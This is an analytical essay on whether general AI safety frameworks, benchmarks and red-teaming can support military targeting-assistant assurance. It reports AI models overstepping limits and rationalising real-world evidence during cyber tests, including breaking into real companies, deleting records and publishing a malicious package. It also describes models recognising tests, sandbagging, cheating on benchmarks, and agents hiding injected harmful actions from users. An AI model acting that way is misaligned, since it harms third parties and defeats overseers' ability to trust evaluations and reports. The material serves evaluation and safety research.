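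This criticism is partly out of date. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model first reaches a defined capability level, and a safety case then informs the assessment of the remaining risk, which is closer to the conventional order. However, AI researchers sometimes still define a safety case without mentioning a particular use or setting, the part of the definition that matters most to a military user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is one example.

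Harm from the vocabulary is harder to show. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that the vocabulary can mislead the officials responsible for managing risk, who may approve a system that only looks compliant. They discuss Task Force Lima, which the Department of Defense established to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. The task force chose capability evaluations, and its work ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". This is evidence that a military body adopted the developers' approach, but it doesn't show that a redefined word misled anyone.

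### Thresholds without numbers

Khlaaf and Myers West single out the claim that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe". To check it, an assessor would have to know how large a catastrophe must be to count and how low its probability has to be.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, looked for such figures in the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. These frameworks explain how the companies will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers scored them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Total scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had set its risk tolerance. The companies also gave no measurable standard for their safeguards, such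 as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

A few AI developers used numbers to define dangerous outcomes. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but removed the figure from a later version of its framework.

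These scores reflect published text, so a company with a vague framework may still have careful internal procedures. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The criteria come from the same industries that Khlaaf and Myers West hold up as models, so low scores show that developers don't follow those industries' practices without showing that the practices would work for AI.

Developers have since revised their frameworks, partly in response to new laws. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, defined by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, uses the same figures for harm from a single incident. The company says it estimates severity and probability for three of its four categories of risk, but its explanation of how it accepts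 risk gives no maximum probability and relies on "holistic judgment". OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) describes as still the foundation of its approach, holds back highly capable models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized".

Anthropic and Google went less far. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and adopts no statutory figure. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that, for example, users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It gives numbers for one capability threshold, including a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but these measure what models can do. Anthropic now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes them for transparency but notes that they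 still rely largely on self-reporting. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It may also count the extra risk from a model as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

So the 2026 revisions brought a figure for severity at OpenAI, but the three companies' rules for accepting risk still set no maximum probability. Jackson and colleagues, writing in September 2026, describe the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability. (Their agreement with the other two reviews counts for less than it might, because several of the same people worked on more than one of them.)

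Even a complete threshold of this kind would be of little use to the headquarters. A mistaken strike on the farmhouse that killed a family of seven would fall far below the threshold of 50 deaths in a single incident. Thirty-three such strikes in a year would kill 231 people, and each would still fall below it. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, one death is enough for the top severity category.

The critics ask for more precision than the military standard requires. MIL-STD-882E allows analysts to describe probability in words, and a senior official can accept a High risk. But it does require a specific hazard, a rating and a named person who accepts the risk, and the developers' frameworks provide nothing equivalent for military hazards. Demanding a number could also produce a misleading one. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range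 and no clear threshold, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that suitable methods may not exist yet. That may excuse developers for not stating a probability, but the headquarters would still lack one.

In a separate post, the AI Now Institute says the lack of evidence strongly supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until developers and armed forces can provide sufficient assurance. This goes further than the military standard, under which an official could still accept the risk.

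### Were the frameworks ever meant for weapons?

Developers could reply that their frameworks address misuse and loss of control, and that nobody offered them as certification for weapons. No developer seems to have said this outright, but their descriptions of scope support it. Anthropic writes that its policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and concentrates on catastrophic risks. Google's framework covers misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. OpenAI's covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. None of these categories covers an officer who approves a strike on the wrong house on the advice of a model that is working normally. Anthropic does mention that misaligned models could eventually be a concern inside governments, but it means sabotage by the model.

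The reply is probably right about the documents. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI laboratories are proposing capability evaluations so that they can deploy models for decision support, intelligence, targeting and defence against drones. Companies clearly want to sell models for such uses, but it is less clear that they have presented these frameworks as sufficient evidence that the models are safe for them.

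But a developer who makes this reply can no longer claim that the framework replaces military safety testing. If the framework doesn't cover mistaken targets, a military buyer can't cite it as evidence about them. The buyer then has to produce that evidence itself, and will have none if it assumed the developer had already done so.

An earlier paper, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), addresses the narrow scope of such policies. It argues that the debate about AI and national security had concentrated on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armed forces were already using AI. Its main examples are Gospel and Lavender, Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza. Khlaaf and her colleagues acknowledge that these are not general-purpose models, so the examples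 show how much is at stake in targeting software but not how often a language model would fail in that role. They call the danger from AI-assisted weapons development hypothetical, but their argument doesn't depend on this, because a government can worry about both dangers.

Part of the paper is out of date because it criticises a US executive order that the government rescinded in January 2025. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a level that almost no model had reached.

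The paper's concern about shared models still applies because companies adapt commercial models for military customers, and an enemy may have access to the commercial version. In the case of the target-proposal assistant, an enemy could try hundreds of wordings of a planted message on the public model, then transmit the one that worked. Attackers can also recover some training data by questioning a model, without access to its internal parameters. That data often includes personal information about civilians, which could help an armed force find and track people. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that military AI and personal data may need to be kept separate from commercial models.

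Their proposal is mainly about procurement, but it also affects testing. Testers at the headquarters can find out whether a particular planted message changes the list of targets, but not how much an enemy has practiced on the public model, so a hazard analysis should assume considerable practice.

### Can a model handle what it was not trained on?

Both papers say that deep neural networks, the type of software behind language models, "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution and training data sets". If this were true, it would nearly settle the question in the critics' favor, because war regularly produces situations that nobody has recorded.

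In that form the claim is false. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, all of which were new. In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical statements that had long been open. A defender could say that such proofs remain within the training distribution because they recombine known techniques, but a distribution that broad might include most military problems too. No one could then use the claim to work out what a model can't do.

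Success at mathematical proofs is weak evidence of reliability in unfamiliar conditions. A system can make many attempts at a proof, and software can check each step and discard the failures before anyone relies on them. The headquarters has no software that can check whether a family has moved back into a farmhouse. It also needs acceptable results across all 65,700 entries a year, including those based on a dialect or a kind of report that the model has rarely seen.

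Khlaaf and Myers West cite more direct evidence on this point. Research found that general-purpose models were less accurate in languages other than English, especially Arabic, which they connect to the Israeli military's translation of intercepted calls. That research is older than today's models, so testers would have to repeat the measurements before applying them to a current system. The argument against substitution depends only on the claim that good results on familiar material do not establish good results on unfamiliar material. The Department of Defense manual's requirement for test data unlike the training data rests on a similar assumption.

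### Is human performance the right yardstick?

People who approve targets without AI also make mistakes, so a natural question is whether officers do better with the target-proposal assistant than without it. Claims that AI reduces civilian casualties depend on this kind of comparison. Khlaaf and Myers West exclude human performance from their own analysis, though they report that some people want average human performance to be the only threshold for acceptable risk.

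Critics note that the classic literature on risk did not compare machines with people, because human labour could not replace a nuclear reactor. They think a human benchmark measures how well a system achieves its purpose, while safety is about the harm the system does in pursuing that purpose. AI systems also fail in different ways from humans, and their failures are harder to predict. Critics also cite research on self-driving cars, where companies have used misleading comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable systems.

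The argument from history does not fit this case, because officers and analysts chose targets long before language models existed. The distinction between purpose and harm doesn't rule out a comparison either, because a tester can compare harm by counting the mistaken approvals officers make with and without the assistant. For AI risks in general, Raman and colleagues similarly recommend judging an increase in risk against an appropriate base case.

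The concern about misleading comparisons is well founded, though. Suppose officers without the assistant approve 1,000 targets a year and 1 in 200 is the wrong house, which makes five mistaken strikes. With the assistant, they approve 10,000 targets a year and 1 in 1,000 is wrong, which makes ten. A company could truthfully advertise that the assistant cut the error rate by four-fifths, even though twice as many families were being hit by mistake.

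Averages can also hide how errors are distributed. Twenty officers are unlikely to misread the same report in the same way on the same night, but if a software update strips the dates from old reports, the assistant can make the same mistake in every district at once. This supports Khlaaf and Myers West's point about different kinds of failure, but it is a reason to compare errors by type and total as well as by rate, rather than to refuse the comparison.

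A force that ignores human performance could also reject an assistant for missing an absolute threshold even though using it would lead to fewer mistaken strikes in total. But if unaided officers hit the wrong house five times a year, an assistant that reduces this to four may still be unacceptable. A force therefore needs both an absolute threshold and a comparison with unaided officers. For the comparison, it could give two groups of officers the same week of reports, provide only one group with the assistant, and let that group approve as many targets as it normally would.

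## Do general capability scores predict performance in a military system?

Suppose a developer reports that a model picked out the right building in 94 per cent of test reports, and a headquarters wants to know how often its target-proposal assistant will propose the wrong house. To estimate that error rate from the test score, the headquarters must assume that the test items measure skill at reading reports, that proposing targets depends mainly on this skill, that the model does as well inside the assistant as it did alone, and that the assistant does as well in the field as in the laboratory. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the developer calculated the score correctly.

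### How evaluators build and score a test

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, is a typical example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. The test's builders collected problem reports from 12 open-source software projects, along with the human-written fix for each. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own. Software checks that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The model must pass every check to pass an item, and its score is the share of items it passes. Experts reviewed 1,699 candidate items and kept 500.

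Few military tasks have answers that software can check in this way. It takes judgement to decide whether a paragraph fairly represents four intelligence reports, so evaluators ask people or, more cheaply, another language model. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025), Karen O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, says she thinks AI judges may suit questions with exactly one correct answer, but that human experts may be better at grading summaries and reasoning. AI judges also make mistakes, so a score depends on the judge as well as on the system being tested.

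The effect can be large. Suppose 80 per cent of the assistant's summaries are accurate, and the judge accepts 98 per cent of the accurate ones. It also accepts 40 per cent of the inaccurate ones because they read well. The reported score is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40, or about 86 per cent. An evaluator who knows both acceptance rates can recover the true figure by calculating (0.864 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.80. But human experts have to grade a sample of summaries to find those rates, which is the work evaluators hoped to avoid. The rates may also change when the judge grades a model that writes more persuasively.

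O'Brien also warns that the usual margins of error for pass-or-fail results assume independent and interchangeable trials, like tosses of one coin. If earlier questions stay in the model's input, they can influence its later answers. Items can also share a cause of failure. Suppose 500 test reports come from 20 informants, one of whom refers to houses by the names of their previous owners. A model that can't interpret these references may get all 25 of his reports wrong. A margin of error that treats the 500 reports as independent trials will be too narrow.

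### From test items to the skill

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites the review's findings that only 53.4 per cent of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity and only 16 per cent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

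Even carefully built benchmarks contain faulty problems. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. These make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. In one case, the tests required a function name that did not appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

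OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If the estimate is right, only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' histories.

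The wording and layout of a test can also matter. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) ranked models on a set of benchmarks and compared the results with earlier published rankings. On ten benchmarks the two sets of rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others that required answers in an exact format, the correlation was only 0.25, likely because the earlier evaluators included worked examples in their prompts and the later ones did not. A buyer who relied on one of those four rankings might have chosen the model that best guessed the answer format.

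Contamination is a different problem, in which a model's training data includes the test questions and answers. To look for it, OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the SWE-bench Verified items. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some items. Google's model did so for one item when given only the item's identification number.

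O'Brien recommends that evaluators write their own test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to offer another solution, in which outside organisations supply unpublished data and NIST tests models on it without releasing it. The programme, AI Technology Evaluation, opened in July with three tests and results from one model (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to add hundreds of tests and to accept sensitive but unclassified government data. A headquarters whose intercepts are classified would therefore still need its own hidden test set, like the independent test data that the Department of Defense manual requires.

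Hiding the test data solves only the problem of contamination. In its guidance on the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

### From the skill to the military task

General capability scores predict scores on other benchmarks. Zhu studied 421 configurations of recent models (each a model at a particular effort setting) on 12 benchmarks, including four "economic" benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that take several steps. Among the 96 configurations with results on all 12, those that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others (average rank correlation 0.79), and the economic benchmarks did not form a distinct group. A buyer who knows how a model did on academic tests can therefore make a reasonable guess about how it will do on a professional benchmark.

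However, that guess is still about another benchmark. Even if the rankings correlate, the best model may also fail often. If every model on the market misread the local dialect, general scores might still rank them correctly, but none would be fit for the headquarters.

Results are more mixed when benchmark scores are compared with performance on tasks outside the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores on common-sense tests unevenly predicted performance on tasks that require understanding what people mean in context. Repairing faulty benchmarks helped little, because the repaired versions ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals.

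METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared benchmark results with the judgement of working programmers (METR 2026). It asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 code changes written by AI models, most of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's automated checks. The maintainers reviewed them as they would any other contribution, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them, so METR adjusted the AI results for the maintainers' inconsistency. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed.

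Some of the rejected changes were just untidy, but others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would revise a change after review, and better instructions might have closed much of the gap. The study also covered only three projects, and its newest model dates from 2025. A newer model might do better, but the headquarters could not tell that from its benchmark score.

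A similar gap could easily appear at the headquarters. An answer key can record that a report refers to the third house on the left, but an experienced targeting officer would also ask who lives there now, whether the second source just repeats the first, and whether the matter can wait for another drone flight. O'Brien therefore suggests that testers start with what users do, break each job into mental steps, and test the system on each kind of step. Evaluations written for military tasks are meant to narrow this gap.

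### From the model to the system

The developer's 94 per cent may partly reflect the software around the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that this software affects a model's SWE-bench Verified result as much as the model's own ability does. The headquarters should expect a different result if it puts the same model inside different software.

O'Brien lists five groups of factors that testers need to vary or record when they test a language model as part of a system. She assumes a common design in which the model answers from a stored collection of documents, which is close to how the target-proposal assistant works.

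| Group | What testers could vary or record | Example at the headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Experience, workload, deadlines, typing errors, false assumptions | An officer asks which report confirms the rocket store, and none does |
| Tasks | Mental difficulty, number of steps | Listing every report about a street, or weighing two that conflict |
| Documents | Format, scan quality, age, authority, errors | A blurred patrol report that a later one has replaced |
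| System | Software version and configuration | An update changes which reports the search function finds |
| Answers | Number of sources to combine, consistency, correct refusals | The assistant should answer that it can't tell whether a house is occupied |

The officer's mistaken question matters because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can make a model too ready to agree with its user. O'Brien suggests including questions with a false premise, questions whose correct answer is "no", and questions that the documents can't answer. Testers can also ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it. An assistant that finds a confirming report because a tired officer expects one is dangerous, even if it does well on questions without false premises.

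Nobody can test every combination. Just ten factors with three settings each produce 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, almost as many as the 65,700 entries the headquarters handles in a year. O'Brien says testers have to choose which combinations to test based on the expected conditions of use, the needs of the people involved and the resources available. She also advises repeating the tests when the system changes, because small changes can noticeably affect performance.

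### A test connected to the real internet

The way a system is configured can create a hazard. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. Each model was told that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

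Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. A third model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Anthropic found three incidents when it first searched about 141,000 test records, but it did not find a fourth until August.

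Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. The September assessment put more of the blame on the models, which had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

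Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed the potential for misconduct this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its limits and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A hazard analyst could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, and recommended checking the connection before every run, without predicting the model's behaviour. A score for hacking skill would have helped to estimate how much damage an escape could do, but it could not have shown that the connection was open.

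The conditions were unusual because the models had orders to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its commercial products. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the headquarters could make a similar mistake with a perfectly obedient model. Suppose its staff rehearse with invented reports about real streets, and someone leaves the rehearsal feed connected when the live shift begins. The assistant would then summarise an invented report accurately and propose a real address.

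### From the laboratory to the field

Even a valid test of the complete assistant can mislead if its mix of cases differs from the mix in the field. Suppose half the buildings in a test are military and half are civilian, and the assistant classifies 94 per cent of each correctly. Then 94 per cent of the buildings it proposes as targets are military. Now suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 buildings in the reports from a real district are military. With the same accuracy, the assistant proposes 47 of the 50 military buildings and 57 of the 950 civilian ones, so only 45 per cent of its proposals are military.

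A system's operational profile is the set of situations it will encounter and how often each occurs. A developer who doesn't know where a customer will use a model can't test it against the right profile. The customer may not know the profile either, especially at the start of a war.

Another problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether records of chats and longer tasks came from tests or real use. Of the 746 records, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Because the researchers asked the models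 directly, the study shows that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted or act on it.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can distort the result by behaving better because of the test, or worse because nothing in a simulation seems to matter. It might also underperform on purpose, or cheat. Evidence on how often any of this happens is mixed.

In *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers measured how far models' own values biased their answers, then added a sentence telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Bias fell for almost all the models they showed. This suggests that models behave differently when they know about a test, but also that most had not already treated the unlabelled prompts as tests. Anthropic saw the opposite effect when it recreated its incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of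 150 runs, and in every one of those its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Two newer models did so in about a third of runs, again only after they had described the environment as simulated. (The software running the simulation was actively trying to provoke misconduct, so these rates do not carry over to ordinary use.)

Other findings are more reassuring. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models mentioned being in a test in fewer than 5 per cent of cases under every condition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues note that models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting such remarks gives only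 a minimum estimate of how often they do. *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports a real case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

If the headquarters' model can detect a test, this probably distorts measurements of its conduct more than measurements of its reading accuracy. It has little obvious reason to misread an address in a test and read it correctly in the field. Whether it respects the list of protected sites when a commander presses for more targets could depend more on whether it treats the situation as real. Testers can make tests more realistic by using recorded traffic in its original format. They could also slip test entries into the live queue, but would then need a separate safeguard to remove those entries before anyone planned a strike on them.

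### What general evaluations are good for

General evaluations are still useful. They are cheap, and evaluators can repeat them exactly and run the same items on every model. A week-long exercise with twenty officers is expensive, and the headquarters could hardly hold one for each of ten candidate models. A few days of automated testing might show that six of the ten can't read the local language well enough and that two others ignore instructions in long documents. The officers can then test only the remaining two.

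This kind of screening requires much weaker evidence from a score than a safety claim does. A model must read the reports accurately to propose targets safely, but accurate reading isn't enough, so testers can reject a model for a poor reading score but can't approve it on the basis of a good one. They should still check why a model scored badly before they reject it, because a strict answer key or a badly worded prompt can make a capable model fail. Despite its results, METR also thinks benchmarks are informative and can be used to compare models.

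O'Brien compares the use of benchmarks in universities and companies to the military's developmental testing. She adds that benchmarks may sometimes be useful in operational experiments, but that the Department of Defense does not need them for a successful test. The comparison fits the use of benchmarks for screening well, because operational testing still follows. But it overstates the value of general benchmarks in one respect, because developmental testing checks a system against its specification, and nobody wrote these benchmarks to do that for the target-proposal assistant.

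NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. Such an assessment could include both a general benchmark and tests with real users.

The headquarters could also run a quick reading test after deployment. If the supplier updates the model and its score falls from 94 to 85 per cent, the staff have good reason to stop using the new version until they know why. If the score stays at 94 per cent, they still need to check that the dates are reaching the model.

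## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

Red-teamers can adapt each attempt to the last one, so they can find failures that a fixed set of test items would miss. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, red-teaming is effective at finding vulnerabilities in practice, but red teams sometimes miss them. The conclusions a headquarters can draw from a red team's report depend on what the team attacked, how it chose its attacks and why it stopped.

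### From war games to chatbots

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, while a blue team represented the United States. Such an exercise tests both a plan and the people who carry it out, because the blue team has to notice what the red team is doing and respond.

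In security work, professional red-teamers try to break into a building or computer network while a blue team tries to keep them out, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. AI developers took the term from cybersecurity but usually left out the blue team. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models by typing prompts. They tried, for example, to make a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming has shrunk from a critical-thinking exercise about whether a solution suits a problem to a search for technical flaws in models.

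CSET, like Khlaaf and Myers West, notes that prompt attacks are closer to boundary or stress testing than to cybersecurity red-teaming. The table compares the methods at the headquarters that has the target-proposal assistant.

| Method | Starting point | Example | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity red-teaming | A realistic enemy | Steal an analyst's password and alter the list of protected sites | A way in, and whether anyone noticed |
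| AI red-teaming | An output nobody wants | Reword a planted message until the assistant obeys it | An input that defeats the model |
| Boundary testing | A stated limit | Enter a latitude of 90.1 degrees | A fault at the edge of the specification |
| Stress testing | The normal load | Send ten times the usual number of reports | The load at which the system fails |

Red-teaming only partly resembles boundary testing. An engineer testing latitudes knows that the limits are −90 and 90 degrees, and can finish testing them. Ordinary language has no such limits, so a red-teamer can't tell how many kinds of wording remain untried. Boundary testing also checks a written requirement. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI red-teamers ignore the context needed to judge a harm, and therefore can't show that a system meets its safety or security requirements.

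### Searching is different from sampling

Suppose testers want to know how often the assistant puts a building in the wrong place. They could draw 1,000 entries at random from a typical year and check each one. If three are wrong, they would estimate an error rate of 0.3 per cent. The estimate applies to the whole year, within a margin of error, because the sample has roughly the same mix of cases as the year.

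Red-teamers test cases where they expect trouble. They might suspect that the assistant gets confused when a report mixes two coordinate systems, write 200 such reports, and find that it misplaces the building in 60 of them. The failure rate is 30 per cent, but only for those reports. If 1 in 2,000 real entries mixes coordinate systems, about 33 of the year's 65,700 entries will do so, and the assistant will misplace the building in about ten of them, or 0.015 per cent of all entries. This estimate assumes that the invented reports are as confusing as the real ones.

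The random sample of 1,000 entries would probably have missed the fault, since the chance of it appearing was only about 14 per cent. The red team found the fault, but couldn't have calculated its frequency without knowing how often real reports mix coordinate systems.

The failure rate in use is Σ p(x) f(x), where p(x) is the share of situation x in the operational profile and f(x) is the probability that the system fails in that situation. A red team measures Σ q(x) f(x), where q(x) is the share of its attempts that it spends on x. It deliberately spends more attempts on situations where it expects the system to fail, so its result usually exceeds the failure rate in ordinary use. A statistician who knew both p and q could correct for this, but red-teamers change q after every attempt, and nobody knows p for messages that an enemy has not yet written.

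*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler illustration. A team that makes one successful attack and stops would report a failure rate of 100 per cent, but if it also tried 99 attacks that failed, it would report 1 per cent, even though the model is equally vulnerable.

One successful attack is enough to refute a claim such as "the assistant never obeys instructions in an intercept", however many other attempts failed. Finding no successful attack is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the team may have run out of time, money or ideas.

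### What researchers at Carnegie Mellon found

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, examined how people were using the term in AI. They studied six exercises from public reports, which covered Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher, two versions of Claude and the models at DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises and papers differed in five ways:

- The purpose, which was often vague. One exercise looked for risks to national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general.
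- The threat model, meaning the risk or attacker that the team had in mind. Some researchers assumed that attackers could only type prompts, and others that they could tamper with the training data.
- The thing under test, including the version of the model, its safeguards and its stage of development.
- The setting. Crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, but in two cases red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release.
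- The decisions that followed. In only half the cases did the organisers publish specific examples of what they had found, and it was often hard to tell whether developers had fixed the problems.

Some testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and did not try harder ones. At the headquarters, a team with one day would probably collect many rude or biased summaries and never try to forge a convincing intercept.

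None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model, but each revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods (toxicity scores, human ratings and question-answering benchmarks) seemed to have missed. This is good evidence that red-teaming contributes something. Nobody had carried out a military hazard analysis of these models, so the study can't show what red-teaming would add to one. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

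The study is now partly out of date. It relied on what companies had published by early 2024, and the executive order that prompted much of it, which mentioned red-teaming eight times, is no longer in force. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes work at Microsoft in which testers imitated real attacks on whole products. In *AI Red Teaming*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency now treats red-teaming as one part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

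*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same Carnegie Mellon researchers, compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack, a scan of the target or an attack on its conventional software. None of the cybersecurity papers reported an attack on an AI component. An enemy of the headquarters would be willing to combine the two kinds of attack, for instance by stealing a password to get a forged report into the feed.

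Sinha and colleagues therefore want to merge AI and cybersecurity red teams. AI testers would adopt formal rules of engagement and adversary emulation, the practice of copying how a realistic enemy works. Claude models broke into real companies during cybersecurity tests, which is a good reason to have such rules, provided that someone also checks whether the models can reach the internet. Some researchers would rather keep the fields apart because they think AI differs too much from other software and cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whichever kind of flaw it uses.

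### Thousands of attackers

The company Gray Swan AI has since run much larger exercises as public competitions. The two described below tested AI agents, which produce text and also use tools such as email. Both included indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a message planted among the headquarters' intercepts.

| | Spring 2025 | Later competition |
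|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that in the first competition every model failed repeatedly on every type of forbidden behaviour. The average success rate was 27.1 per cent for indirect attacks, 5.7 per cent for direct attacks and 12.7 per cent overall. These rates depend heavily on the method of counting. The organisers divided successes by user sessions, whereas dividing by attempts gives about 3.4 per cent overall.

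Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe the second competition, which added a condition that matters to the headquarters. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model carried out the harmful action and also gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. The other nine checked only one of the two. All 13 models failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. (Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, are co-authors.)

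An officer who reads only the assistant's summary could easily miss an attack of this sort. However, Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results do not measure the frequency of real attacks. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew which action they had to cause. An enemy outside the headquarters would have to discover both first. But participants could not adapt their attack within a conversation, though some real attackers can.

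The number of successes against each model rose roughly in step with the number of attempts until the competition ended. There was no sign that the search was nearly complete, and another week would probably have brought more successes. Some successes may have exploited the same flaw, though, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and participants could score again by rewording an attack that had already worked.

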